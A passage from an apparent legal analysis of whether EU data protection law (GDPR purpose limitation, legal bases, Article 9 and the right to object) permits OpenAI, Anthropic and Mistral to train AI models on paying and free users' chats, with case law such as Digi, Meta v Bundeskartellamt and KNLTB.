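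If OpenAI relied on *Digi*, it would argue that a chatbot that gives bad advice about drugs is faulty, that chats reveal the faults, and that training corrects them. This argument works for some uses of chats. For example, an engineer who replays a failed chat to find out why the reply broke off is doing much the same as Digi did.

General training is less like Digi's tests. Digi was repairing the database it used to serve the customers whose data it had copied. A new model serves all users and may be released after the subscriber has cancelled. OpenAI also provides ChatGPT Plus to people who have opted out of training, which suggests that it can perform the contract without training on the subscriber's own chats. The Court had no reason to consider sensitive data, which chats often contain. Digi could also end its reuse by deleting the copy, while a company cannot easily remove one chat's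 influence from a model's weights.

*Digi* offers quite strong support for debugging but only weak support for general training, so a company would be unwise to use the case to justify training it had not announced.

### Research and statistics

A presumption in Article 5(1)(b) could help AI companies more than *Digi* does. Further processing for scientific research or statistics does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the company applies the safeguards in Article 89(1). These include using as little data as possible and, where the purpose allows, using data that no longer identify anyone.

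A profit motive does not rule out research. The GDPR's preamble interprets the term broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work. For private projects, CNIL proposes five criteria, which a company should in principle meet together:

- the project aims at new results;
- it rests on original ideas that add to scientific knowledge;
- its outcome is uncertain;
- it follows a plan, a budget and a scientific method;
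- others can reproduce its results or apply them elsewhere.

CNIL's example is a project that tests whether machine learning can work well with less training data, using a documented scientific approach intended for publication. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained open models on users' complaints and published their method, so their academic work fits this description well. A company's routine training of its next commercial model fits less well. The company may meet the criteria of novelty and uncertainty, but it usually keeps its data and much of its method secret, so others can't reproduce the result. If it runs a publishable experiment on chats, the presumption may cover the experiment, but the company would still have to justify using the same chats for the product it sells.

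Training extracts patterns from many texts, and the company has no interest in any particular subscriber, so it could argue that training is a statistical purpose. The Working Party accepted that statistical purposes can be commercial, as in market research. It also distinguished between looking for general trends and analysing individuals, and training looks more like looking for trends.

According to the GDPR's preamble, statistical processing produces aggregate data that nobody uses to support decisions about a particular person. A table of average ages is aggregate data, but a language model can sometimes repeat a passage from its training data, and people use it to write, advise and sometimes decide about individuals. A court could accept the comparison with statistics for a narrow tool that counts common complaints in chats, but it would have to read "statistics" very broadly to include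 a general chatbot.

The Working Party was stricter about health data and thought researchers should in principle reuse it only with consent or under a specific law. The Commission's proposal to amend the GDPR would define scientific research more broadly. Under current law, commercial training as a whole probably falls outside the presumption that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose.

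### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic promised not to train on consumer chats unless its systems had flagged a chat for safety review, the user had reported the material to Anthropic (for example, through the feedback buttons), or the user had explicitly opted in. In August 2025, it announced a switch to training by default, which applied only to new chats and old chats that a user resumed.

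Suppose a Claude Pro subscriber in France described an illness in May 2025 and later left the training setting on. The table applies the five factors to three cases.

| Factor | Old chat, never reopened | Old messages in a resumed chat | New chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Fairly close if training improves Claude | The same | The same |
| Context | A promise not to train without an opt-in | The same promise, followed by a notice and a setting | A notice and a setting before the user writes anything |
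| Nature of the data | Health data | Health data | Depends on what the user now writes |
| Consequences | The user loses control of a finished chat | One new message makes the whole chat available | The user can decide what to reveal |
| Safeguards | De-identification | De-identification and the setting | De-identification and the setting |
| Likely result | Incompatible | Doubtful | No test needed if Anthropic declared training clearly |

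If Anthropic had trained on old chats, it would have had one good argument that training was not a new purpose. Its 2024 policy already listed training on users' inputs and outputs as a purpose, with legitimate interests as the legal basis, and a later version still listed training. That argument considers only the lists of purposes.

The Working Party warned against that approach because it rewards companies for drafting broad lists. It preferred to ask how people would understand the purpose in context. Both versions of the policy contained the promise not to train outside the three situations, and a reader would naturally assume that this promise limited the listed purpose. Training on all old chats would therefore have been a new purpose for most of them.

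In a similar example from the Working Party, a photo-sharing site promises that users' pictures will be shared only "with whom you want, when you want". Two years later it emails them a new policy that lets it use any photos they don't remove within 30 days for any purpose, including its own promotion. The Working Party considered this incompatible and doubted that clicking "I accept" would fix it. Anthropic was more careful because it named a specific use, let people refuse without deleting anything, and excluded old chats that users did not resume.

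Resumed chats are the difficult case. Suppose the subscriber returns to the May chat in November and adds one question about dosage. Anthropic can argue that the subscriber saw the new terms, had a chance to refuse, and chose to continue the conversation. Claude also has to reprocess the earlier messages to answer the new question, so the subscriber is in a sense using them again.

The subscriber can reply that Anthropic collected those messages in May, under its earlier promise, and that retrieving them from storage in November is not a new collection. Few people would expect a short follow-up question to change the terms for the earlier messages. Anthropic could also have taken a less intrusive approach by training only on messages written after the change, or by asking before including the older ones. The new messages alone would be less useful for training, because a question about dosage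 makes little sense without the drug's name, but the company could have used a summary of the older messages with personal details removed.

Anthropic probably could not avoid the compatibility test by treating the training setting as consent from users who simply left it on. The Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not amount to consent. Anthropic would have a stronger case for consent if a user actively switched training on after a clear explanation that this included older messages in resumed chats.

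A regulator could reasonably decide either way about the old messages in a resumed chat. The notice and the setting support Anthropic's case when the content is harmless. They may not be enough for health data, because the original promise was specific and the subscriber relied on it when deciding what to write.

New chats raise fewer problems. Anthropic announced training before the subscriber wrote them, so under *Digi* there is no change of purpose. The subscriber could still argue that the announcement was too vague. If an authority agreed, it would have to reconstruct the purpose, and the notice and setting would count in Anthropic's favour. It would also have to consider whether Anthropic had a valid legal basis, which is a separate question from compatibility.

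### Training on paying users' chats for a model that selects ads

Suppose OpenAI trains a general model on the chats of Plus subscribers who left the training setting on. It later uses that model to read a Free user's question about mattresses and choose an ad to go next to the answer. Did OpenAI use the Plus subscribers' chats for advertising?

OpenAI would say no, because training the model and choosing the ad have separate purposes. It trained on the Plus subscribers' chats to build a language model, and it used the Free user's question to select the ad. The distinction between developing a model and deploying it supports this argument. CNIL acknowledged in its *Summary of contributions* (2024) that developers often adapt models directly to particular uses, which complicates the distinction. CNIL kept the two phases separate anyway, partly because the initial training involves the most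 data.

The subscribers could cite another part of CNIL's guidance in response. If a developer has already identified a single operational use when it builds a system, CNIL treats the purpose of development as directly related to that use. A company that builds a model to select ads is therefore developing it for advertising, even if the people whose chats it used never see an ad.

Whether the training had an advertising purpose depends on what OpenAI intended when it collected and selected the chats. If it trained a general model before it had any plans for ads, using that model for ads later does not turn the earlier training into advertising. OpenAI would need a lawful purpose for showing ads to Free users, but that requirement concerns the Free users' data. If the model had memorised parts of a subscriber's chat, however, running it might also involve that subscriber's personal data.

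OpenAI's position is weaker if it trains a general model now. It already sells ads in ChatGPT, so it can foresee that the model will be able to choose ads. Under CNIL's approach, if OpenAI plans to use the model that way, it should include this in its description of the purpose. OpenAI might say that "text classification", a term from CNIL's own example of a good description, already covers matching a question to a product category. That is technically correct, but few subscribers to an ad-free tier would understand it that way. Leaving ads out would make the purpose less explicit, but it would not make advertising the main purpose of the training.

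If OpenAI fine-tuned a separate model on Plus chats to recognise when someone is ready to buy something, the purpose would be advertising. A declaration that mentions only improving ChatGPT's answers would not cover this, so OpenAI would need either to obtain consent or to pass the compatibility test. It would probably fail the test, because answering a question is only weakly related to selling ads to other people, and the subscribers had paid for a plan without ads.

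We can tell these cases apart by asking what OpenAI would have done without an advertising business. If it would have chosen the same chats and trained the model the same way, advertising was at most a side benefit. If it picked chats because they mentioned shopping, or rewarded the model for predicting clicks, advertising influenced the training. The evidence would be in the company's selection criteria, training instructions and records of processing. Article 30 of the GDPR requires the records of processing to state the purposes, and the company must show them to a data protection authority on request.

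## The legal basis for training on paying users' chats

A company that declared training as a purpose from the start still needs a legal basis for it. OpenAI lists its legal bases in a table at the end of its European policy of 24 August 2026. These entries matter most to a subscriber:

| Use of personal data | Legal basis OpenAI names | Does it affect a Plus subscriber? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts | Contract | Yes |
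| Choosing personalised ads | Consent | No |
| Choosing generic ads | Legitimate interests | No |
| Reporting ad results to advertisers | Legitimate interests | No |
| Training models on chats | Legitimate interests | Yes, if training is on or the subscriber rates an answer |

When a user upgrades from Free to Plus, the three advertising uses end and OpenAI no longer needs a legal basis for them. Training continues on the same legal basis as before, because it never depended on the ads. None of the three earlier versions of the policy that PPC Land reviewed mentions advertising, yet OpenAI (2024) already told European users that it might train ChatGPT's models on their content.

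Anthropic shows no ads, so its policy has no advertising entries to remove. ConductAtlas's comparison of Anthropic's January and July 2026 policies shows that the company names both consent and legitimate interests as legal bases for training. The January version linked consent to users who submit feedback. The July version drops that explanation, but it still most naturally reads as applying consent to feedback and legitimate interests to the chats of everyone who left the training setting on. The July entry also mentions scientific research, which is not one of the six legal bases in Article 6, so Anthropic would still need consent or legitimate interests.

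According to ThePrint, the July policy applies to Claude Free, Pro and Max, so paying does not change the legal basis for training. Anthropic lists "Claude remains ad-free" and users' control over training as separate commitments.

### Contract

Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR lets a company use personal data when this is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. The Court of Justice interpreted "necessary" strictly in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). In 2019 Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta, Facebook's owner, collecting data about Facebook users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linking it to their accounts. One possible justification was that Meta needed the data to personalise what users saw.

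The Court ruled that the use must be objectively indispensable to an integral part of what the company owes the user. The company must show that it could not deliver the main subject of the contract without the use, and that it has no workable, less intrusive alternative. A use does not qualify just because the contract mentions it or because it is helpful. If a contract covers several services that can run independently, a court must assess each one separately. Personalised content appeared to fail this test, because Meta could offer a social network without it.

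Using a subscriber's chats to answer their prompts is clearly necessary for the contract. Training on those chats probably isn't, since OpenAI provides the same plan to subscribers who have switched training off. The test concerns the contract with one particular subscriber, whose own chats make no noticeable difference to the model they use. That is true even if, as a company might argue, subscribers pay for a service that keeps improving and the company can't improve it without anyone's chats. The company could fairly object that this reasoning makes every single chat dispensable, although the chats are valuable together. But that is a general interest in having data, which the GDPR covers under a different legal basis, legitimate interests.

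Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on contract for training, and Meta's experience with personalised ads suggests why a company would be wary of doing so. As Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* recounts, Meta first claimed that the ads were part of its contract with users. Regulators rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. Meta then switched to legitimate interests, but the Court ruled against it that July, and regulators banned the practice first in Norway and then across the EU, which left Meta with consent. OpenAI chose consent for personalised ads from the beginning, but not for training.

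### Consent

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. For training, this means that:

- the subscriber can refuse without suffering for it;
- the request concerns training and is separate from other matters, such as new terms of service;
- the subscriber knows who will use the chats and what for;
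- the subscriber does something to agree.

Under Article 7, the company must also be able to prove that the person consented, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Regulators have considered the separate question of whether a company may charge people who refuse consent, but mostly in connection with advertising.

A toggle that the company has already set to "on" does not meet the GDPR's requirement that consent be unambiguous. In *Planet49*, the Court of Justice reasoned that nobody can tell whether a person who left a pre-ticked box ticked had agreed or had just not read the text. The same reasoning applies to a subscriber who has never opened ChatGPT's data controls.

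Anthropic's 2025 notice is a slightly harder case because users clicked a button. According to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025), existing users saw a pop-up about updated terms with a large black "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, a training toggle already set to "On". Anthropic could argue that clicking "Accept" with the toggle in view was an affirmative action. But the button accepted the new terms as a whole, so the click does not show a specific decision about training. Article 7(2) requires a written request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from other matters. Two equally prominent buttons for allowing and refusing training would come much closer to valid consent.

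A company has practical reasons to avoid relying on consent. Fewer people would allow training if they had to opt in, and those who did could withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal wouldn't make earlier training unlawful, but the company would have to stop using the chats in new training runs. It also couldn't simply switch to legitimate interests at that point, because the EDPB's guidelines on consent treat such a switch as unfair to people who were told they had a choice.

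### Legitimate interests: what the company wants and whether it needs chats

The lawfulness of default training therefore depends mostly on legitimate interests. In September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, OpenAI's lead authority, asked the EDPB how AI developers can justify relying on them. The EDPB replied in December with its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). To use this legal basis, a company must pursue a legitimate interest, need the personal data for it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

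The interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. One of the EDPB's examples of such an interest is developing a conversational agent to assist users, a description that fits ChatGPT and Claude well.

A commercial interest can be a legitimate interest under the GDPR as long as it is not contrary to the law. The Court of Justice held this in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), usually called *KNLTB* after the Dutch tennis association that brought the case. In 2018 the association sold its members' contact details to a sports shop and a gambling company. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €525,000, arguing that an interest is legitimate only if a law recognises it, but the Court rejected that argument.

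OpenAI also refers to the interests of "broader society". In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice declined to rule on a similar interest, "research and innovation for social good", because nobody had explained how it justified Meta's use of the data. The court also held that a private company cannot rely on an interest in helping to prosecute crime, because that is unrelated to its business. Improving its models is part of OpenAI's business, so it doesn't need society's interests to pass this part of the test. They may still count later, when a court balances the company's interests against the subscriber's.

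Necessity is harder to show. The EDPB asks whether the use will achieve the purpose and whether the company has a less intrusive way to achieve it. Research on training from user conversations suggests that chats do help, so the dispute is mainly about the second question.

*KNLTB* gives subscribers a good argument. The Court of Justice noted that the tennis association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their data passed on. This might have been less intrusive and equally efficient, though the Court left that for the Dutch court to decide. An AI company could also ask first, as Anthropic did until 2025, and it still developed Claude.

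The companies would answer that asking for consent first works less well for training than for marketing. Each address that a tennis association sells is valuable by itself, but a training set should also represent the people who will use the model. If only enthusiasts opt in, the model may learn little from people who give up after one bad answer. Anthropic abandoned its opt-in, which suggests that it considered the extra data valuable.

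The strength of this reply depends on how good the alternative has to be. In an earlier case about a German register of foreign nationals, Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court, thought an alternative only had to work adequately, even if it worked less well. The Court's wording in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* is more favourable to companies, because other means must reasonably be able to achieve the interest "just as effectively". But the Court also requires the use to be strictly necessary, and another Advocate General, Athanasios Rantos, wrote that it is not enough for the use to be merely useful to the company. If an opt-in produced a slightly worse model, the company would lose on Maduro's standard but perhaps not on the Court's.

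A company could also exclude subscribers and train only on free users' chats. Digiday cites a report that about 35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users were paying for Plus or Pro in July 2026, so excluding them would remove about 4% of users. The loss in useful data could be much larger, since people who pay probably use ChatGPT more and for harder tasks. OpenAI has the figures to measure that loss, and under the accountability principle it has to justify its choice. But excluding only subscribers would still intrude on the privacy of people who can't or won't pay, so it isn't obviously better for data protection.

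A data protection authority would probably accept that a company needs some real conversations to train a good chatbot, but it may not accept that the company needs them from everyone who has not opted out.

### The balance

In the last part of the test, the company weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people whose chats it uses. The result depends on the circumstances of each case, which the EDPB groups into the effects on people, what they can reasonably expect, and any extra safeguards.

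The effects depend partly on the kind of data. Besides the categories in Article 9, the EDPB mentions financial and location data as highly private, and people share a lot of both with chatbots. The scale of the processing and the position of the people affected also matter, for example whether they are children or customers. The EDPB also counts a person's interest in controlling their own data, so a subscriber doesn't have to prove that a model repeated their chat to someone else.

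The company's case is stronger if training benefits the user. OpenAI says in its policy that training helps its models solve "your specific problems" and improves their general capabilities. The general improvement is more certain, because a model trained on millions of chats is not designed to retain what one subscriber needed.

Users' expectations are often the most difficult element for the company. Users may not expect a particular use of their data even if the company has met all its duties to inform them, so mentioning training in the privacy policy does not settle the matter. For models already in use, the EDPB distinguishes between adapting the service to one user and changing it for all customers. A subscriber who tells ChatGPT about an allergy expects it to take the allergy into account in later answers, but may not expect the message to help train a model that other people use.

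In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest. But the Court found it "doubtful" that this interest could override the interests of Facebook's users, given the scale of the data use, its effect on them and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. It left the final assessment to the German court.

This passage is the best authority against default training, but the facts were different. Meta was collecting data from outside Facebook and could follow a large part, if not almost all, of what its users did online. OpenAI trains on what people type into ChatGPT and lets them opt out. A chatbot company can therefore argue that its use is much narrower and easier to foresee. A subscriber can reply that one conversation about a failing marriage may reveal more than a month of browsing. Both points are sound, so the Court's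 doubt is a warning to AI companies but not a ruling against them.

If the balance seems to favour users, the company can add safeguards, but these count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. For example, masking names does not count if data minimisation already requires it.

The training opt-out counts in the companies' favor. Under Article 21, people who object to a use of their data normally have to give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic let users switch training off without giving a reason, and the EDPB lists such an unconditional opt-out as a possible safeguard. It is most valuable when people learn about it before the company uses their data. However, these opt-outs are not fully unconditional, because they don't cover chats that users rate or, at Anthropic, chats flagged in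 safety reviews.

The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can exercise their rights. This would help only if an opt-out covered chats already collected but not yet used for training. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, but extending it to those older chats would be fairly easy.

### The Cologne ruling on public posts

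The best-known European ruling in favour of AI training came from the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 23 May 2025. Meta was about to start training its AI on what adult users had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied for an urgent injunction to stop it, but the court refused.

The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and no equally effective, less intrusive way to pursue it, because training takes large amounts of data that Meta could not fully anonymise in practice. The court then drew on Opinion 28/2024 to weigh the interests. Meta planned to use only public posts, which search engines could also find. It had told users about the plan, and they could object or make their posts private. It had also committed to removing direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

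AI companies can cite the court's findings on interest and necessity, which apply to chats almost as well as to posts. They can also point out that the court accepted an opt-out as a safeguard and did not require consent.

The balance is different for private chats. Someone who publishes a post has already accepted that strangers may read it, so training adds a new use to information that is already public. A subscriber who describes an illness to ChatGPT has told only OpenAI. Facebook users could also protect a post by making it private, but OpenAI may train on a chat even though it is private from the start. If a private post's limited audience was a reason to keep it out of training, the same reasoning would seem to protect a chat.

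The ruling also has limited authority because the court made only a preliminary assessment of the facts and the law, in urgent proceedings, and its view does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether legitimate interests can justify training on private chats. The European Commission's proposed Article 88c would expressly address legitimate interests as a basis for AI, but it isn't law.

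### A free user and a paying user compared

Suppose two people in the EU ask ChatGPT the same question about a pay dispute with an employer. One uses ChatGPT Free and sees ads, and the other pays for Plus. Both have left on the setting that allows training on their chats.

| Element of the balance | Free user | Plus subscriber | Effect of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's interest in better models | Strong | Equally strong, and the chats may be more useful | None, or slightly in OpenAI's favour |
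| Benefit to the user | Access to better models | Access to better models, with higher limits | Small |
| Relationship with OpenAI | User of a free service | Paying customer | Unclear |
| Reasonable expectations | May suspect that a free service uses their data | May assume that the fee covers everything | In the subscriber's favour |
| Content of the chat | Private | Equally private | None |
| Safeguards | Opt-out, removal of some identifiers | The same | None |

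The popular argument for treating subscribers differently is that they give the company money for the service in place of the data that free users give, so a company that takes both from subscribers is compensated twice.

EU law does not really support the first half of this argument. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service was free. Using a free service therefore does not oblige people to give the company their data. If OpenAI's free users have no such obligation, a subscriber's payment can't be what removes it.

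Subscribers have a better argument from their expectations, since someone who pays for an ad-free plan may believe that the company no longer has a use for the chats. The GDPR's preamble and the EDPB both make reasonable expectations part of the balancing test, so a company relying on legitimate interests should correct this belief before the subscriber starts typing, which it could do with one sentence on the payment screen. If OpenAI shows a clear notice there, the subscriber loses most of this advantage over the free user.

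The companies can reply that better models benefit everyone, including subscribers, and that the subscription fee pays for higher usage limits and better models but not for exclusion from training.

The first part is right, and the EDPB allows such benefits to count. But subscribers who opt out get the same models, so the benefits don't depend on a subscriber's own chats. The second part is right about the contract, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the balancing test considers how training affects people and what they could expect, whatever they bought. OpenAI still has to pass that test for free users, who haven't bought exclusion from training either.

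A customer relationship can also help the company claim a legitimate interest. The GDPR's preamble gives a client relationship as an example of when such an interest could exist, because a client knows the company and has some idea of what it does with data. In *KNLTB*, the Court of Justice was troubled that the association's members had no such relationship with the gambling company that received their details. OpenAI uses its own customers' chats to train its own products, which is easier to defend than selling the chats to an unrelated company.

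Payment therefore tips the balancing test slightly in the subscriber's favour, mostly by changing what the subscriber can reasonably expect, and a clear notice can undo that effect. The content of the chat usually matters more than payment. OpenAI could probably justify training on a subscriber's question about spreadsheet formulas, but it would struggle to justify training on a free user's account of a divorce.

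### Chats about health, belief and other sensitive matters

A company that passes the balancing test still needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 before it trains on sensitive data such as a diagnosis. Opinion 28/2024 mentions the prohibition on processing such data but does not analyze it, so a company could follow all three of the EDPB's steps and still break the law.

The Court of Justice interprets the categories in Article 9 broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it ruled that the details customers enter when they order medicines from an online pharmacy are health data. This applies even if the medicines are sold without a prescription and the customer will only probably take them. A subscriber who asks ChatGPT about a drug's side effects reveals at least as much about their health.

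In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not the company is trying to obtain sensitive information, and whether or not the information is correct. An AI company therefore can't avoid the prohibition by saying that it trains on chats to improve its language model and has no wish to learn about anyone's health.

Under the same judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition applies to the whole dataset once it contains one sensitive item that no exception covers. On a literal reading, one unfiltered message about epilepsy could make it unlawful to use a batch of a million chats.

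A company could avoid that result by showing that it can separate the data. OpenAI already keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. If its software can recognise a chat about diabetes in time to withhold an ad, it could presumably recognise the same chat before training. But an overcautious filter is a bigger problem for training, where it would remove many harmless chats, than for advertising, where a wrongly withheld ad loses very little revenue. Leaving out all health chats could also give users worse answers to health questions. These are good reasons to want an exception, but the GDPR doesn't provide one for useful training data.

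The existing exceptions offer little help:

- **Explicit consent** would work, but a default setting does not provide it.
- **Data the person has manifestly made public** may cover some social media posts. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court required a clear choice to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people, and nobody makes that choice by typing into a private chat.
- **Scientific research** and **substantial public interest** both require a basis in EU or national law, and a company's own policy is not enough.
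- **Medical care** covers health professionals and others bound by professional secrecy, which doesn't describe a general chatbot.

Explicit consent is therefore the only realistic exception for most chats. Anthropic already asks users for consent when they connect a health app to Claude, which they can withdraw in their settings. A user may have to agree before the app sends Claude a blood pressure reading, but can type the same reading into a chat where training is on by default.

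A strict reading of Article 9 also makes ordinary answers harder to justify, because a contract is not one of the exceptions either. When someone asks about their own symptoms, a company can argue that the question is an explicit request to use that information for a reply. This is plausible, though a cautious lawyer would want a clearer statement from the user. The argument does not cover training, which the user did not ask for.

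Companies sometimes cite the Court's case law on search engines to avoid the prohibition on processing sensitive data. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court accepted that a search engine cannot check every web page for sensitive data in advance, and that the prohibition applies to it mainly when someone asks it to remove a link. The Cologne court reasoned similarly about sensitive data on other people in public posts. But search engines find pages that others have published, while OpenAI and Anthropic collect chats through their own apps, choose the default setting and decide which chats go into training. They therefore have far more opportunity to deal with sensitive data beforehand.

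Current law provides a strong case against training on health chats by default. The same case applies to free and paying users, because Article 9 does not distinguish between them.

### People who never signed up

Chats also contain information about people who have no account, such as a subscriber's mother who has dementia, or a colleague whose angry email the subscriber pastes in. The GDPR exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, so the subscriber can usually write about these people freely, but the exemption does not cover the company that trains on the chats.

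When a subscriber tells the chatbot about their mother's diagnosis, none of the three legal bases fits the mother well. She has no contract with the company and hasn't consented, and her child can't normally consent for her by leaving a setting on. The company could try to rely on legitimate interests, but she has no relationship with it, has probably received no notice and has no reason to expect that her diagnosis will help train a chatbot. The opt-out is the company's best safeguard in the subscriber's case, but only the subscriber can use it.

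Article 9 also limits training on chats, because it prohibits processing sensitive data, such as health information, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that this prohibition applies whether the information concerns the user or anyone else, and that the exception for published data covers only what people have made public about themselves. Even if a subscriber explicitly agreed to training on their health chats, that agreement would not cover information about their mother's dementia.

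According to ConductAtlas's comparison, Anthropic's July 2026 policy makes users responsible for having the rights or permissions for what they enter. Such a clause may affect whether Anthropic or the user bears the blame, but it can't give Anthropic a legal basis for using the mother's data, because she never agreed to it.

The company would reply that it can't contact everyone its users mention, and often doesn't know who they are. Article 14 of the GDPR excuses a company from informing people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, though the company must still protect their interests. The EDPB wants companies to use this exception sparingly. CNIL also accepts, in *AI and GDPR* (2025), that cost or technical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request to correct or delete data in a model.

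These allowances concern informing people and handling individual requests, and don't supply a missing legal basis or an exception under Article 9. They also make it more important to act before training, since the mother is unlikely to learn about the chat and may be unable to have her data removed afterwards. The company could leave such chats out, or rewrite them so thoroughly that nobody could recognise her.

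## Whether the right to refuse training can depend on payment

A company that trains on chats under legitimate interests must let users object under Article 21 of the GDPR. Users can easily confuse this right with the training opt-out that most AI companies also offer in their account settings. In early 2025, Mistral's chatbot, then called Le Chat, offered such an opt-out to paying users but apparently not to free ones. A French lawyer complained to CNIL that Mistral was charging people for a right they already had.

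### The right to object

A person can object at any time, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop, unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests or it needs the data for legal claims.

The subscriber with the chronic illness could object that the illness is rare, that they live in a small town, and that someone might recognise them from the chat. They needn't prove that training has harmed them. Under the 1995 directive, the person objecting had to show compelling grounds, but the GDPR requires the company to show compelling grounds for continuing. Those grounds must be stronger than an ordinary legitimate interest, so a company may justify training on chats in general and still have to accept one person's objection.

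OpenAI would rarely have compelling grounds for training on one subscriber's chats, since it already trains without the chats of everyone who has opted out. One exception might be a chat in which someone tries to get instructions for making a weapon, because OpenAI could need such examples to train its safety filters.

The need to show a "particular situation" weakens the right to object. Someone who asks only about spreadsheet formulas and simply dislikes AI companies may not have one. For direct marketing, however, Article 21 lets a person object without giving a reason, and the company must always stop.

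The procedure favours the person objecting. A written or oral request is enough, according to CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights*. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) adds that the company must normally respond within a month, or three months for complex cases, and explain any refusal. In the meantime, Article 18 lets the person demand that the company not use the disputed data.

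The company must point out the right to refuse training separately. A short notice on the screen where the user first types would probably meet this duty, but a line near the end of a long privacy policy doesn't.

Article 12(5) requires companies to act on objections free of charge. They may charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act only if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for example because the same person keeps repeating it.

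### When a setting doubles as an objection

A training opt-out can be better for the user than the statutory right in some ways and worse in others.

| | Objection under Article 21 | Training opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The person's particular situation | None |
| Refusal by the company | Possible on compelling grounds | Not while the setting exists |
| Price | Free, with narrow exceptions | Set by the company |
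| Chats covered | Any the company uses under legitimate interests | Those the company chooses, such as only new ones at OpenAI |
| Withdrawal by the company | Impossible | Possible, within the limits of contract and consumer law |

Many companies and advisers treat the setting as a way to exercise the right to object. Since at least November 2025, Mistral AI has said that its account control "allows you to object" to training. The University of Lausanne's *Artificial Intelligence and privacy* recommends a guide to the settings of ChatGPT, Claude, Le Chat and other services for exercising this right.

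If a training opt-out setting is also how users exercise their right to object under Article 21, the company can't charge for it. It also can't remove the setting from one plan unless users of that plan have another easy way to object. The company may lawfully accept objections without reasons, though Article 21 doesn't require it to. If it later withdraws the setting, users keep the statutory right but may then have to give reasons based on their situation.

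The setting should also cover everything that a valid objection covers. OpenAI's opt-out does not apply to older chats, although a subscriber could object to their use too. Mistral AI promises that after an opt-out it "no longer uses your input or output data" for training. It makes no exception for older chats, so its setting is closer to the statutory right.

But Mistral AI still uses chats that a user rates and comments on, whatever the plan. Mistral could argue that the user made a new choice by giving feedback. That is reasonable for the rating and the comment, but less so for the rest of the conversation. Someone who objected because of an illness probably didn't change their mind by giving a bad answer a thumbs down. A user who wants the full statutory right should therefore also write to the company and cite Article 21.

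### The complaint about Le Chat

Mistral launched Le Chat's Pro and Team plans on 6 February 2025. According to Data Phoenix's *Mistral revamped its AI assistant Le Chat*, Pro subscribers could opt out of training and Team customers were excluded by default. Mistral's main rivals did not charge for an opt-out at the time. ChatGPT let free users opt out, and Claude did not train on consumer chats without an opt-in. Data Phoenix nevertheless called charging for an opt-out common in the industry.

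Mistral AI's *Politique de confidentialité* (2025), in force from the same day, made the same distinction. It stated that Mistral trained on free users' chats after commercially reasonable efforts to de-identify them, and that Pro users could opt out at any time through their account. Mistral relied on legitimate interests for both groups.

Jérémy Roche, a lawyer, complained to CNIL within days that Mistral had made the right to object depend on a subscription, which then cost about $15 a month. He argued that Article 12 requires companies to let people exercise their rights for free. The French outlet L'Informé broke the story. *Mistral AI Faces Lawsuit Over Personal Data Breach* also covers it, but its title is inaccurate, since the case was a complaint to a regulator and involved no data breach.

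Mistral replied that users' queries were essential for making its assistant more accurate, and that it had "always provided its users the ability to opt-out".

Whether that was true depends on what counts as an opt-out. The February policy gave everyone, not only subscribers, a right to object by email, by letter or through the help centre. Mistral could therefore say that free users had a way to refuse, even without a setting. But the policy also warned that requests about training had technical limits. A copywriter who had reviewed Le Chat two months earlier, in *Quick Review* (2024), had looked for an opt-out in the free plan's settings and found none. This is only one person's experience, but it fits the wording of the policy.

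If Mistral rejected free users' objections or told them to subscribe, Roche's argument was very strong. If it accepted their emailed objections, Mistral had a better defence. It could say that the statutory right was free and that Pro subscribers were paying for a more convenient way to object without giving reasons.

Article 12(2) still weakens that defence, because it requires companies to make it easier for people to use their rights. Mistral had already built a setting that did this but withheld it from free users, which gave them a reason to upgrade. Mistral would also have struggled to show compelling grounds for training on a free user's chats after they objected, when it let any Pro subscriber refuse without giving a reason.

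Mistral has since changed the product. By 28 November 2025, its policy let users opt out of training on their chats and did not limit this to Pro. By July 2026, its help pages explained how Free, Pro and Education users could turn training off on the web and in the mobile app. CNIL does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint, so it is unclear whether the complaint caused the change.

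### Consent or pay in advertising

The closest debate over paying for privacy is about advertising. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice said that Facebook's users must be free to refuse data uses that the contract does not require, without having to give up the service altogether. Meta therefore had to offer them an equivalent alternative without those uses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

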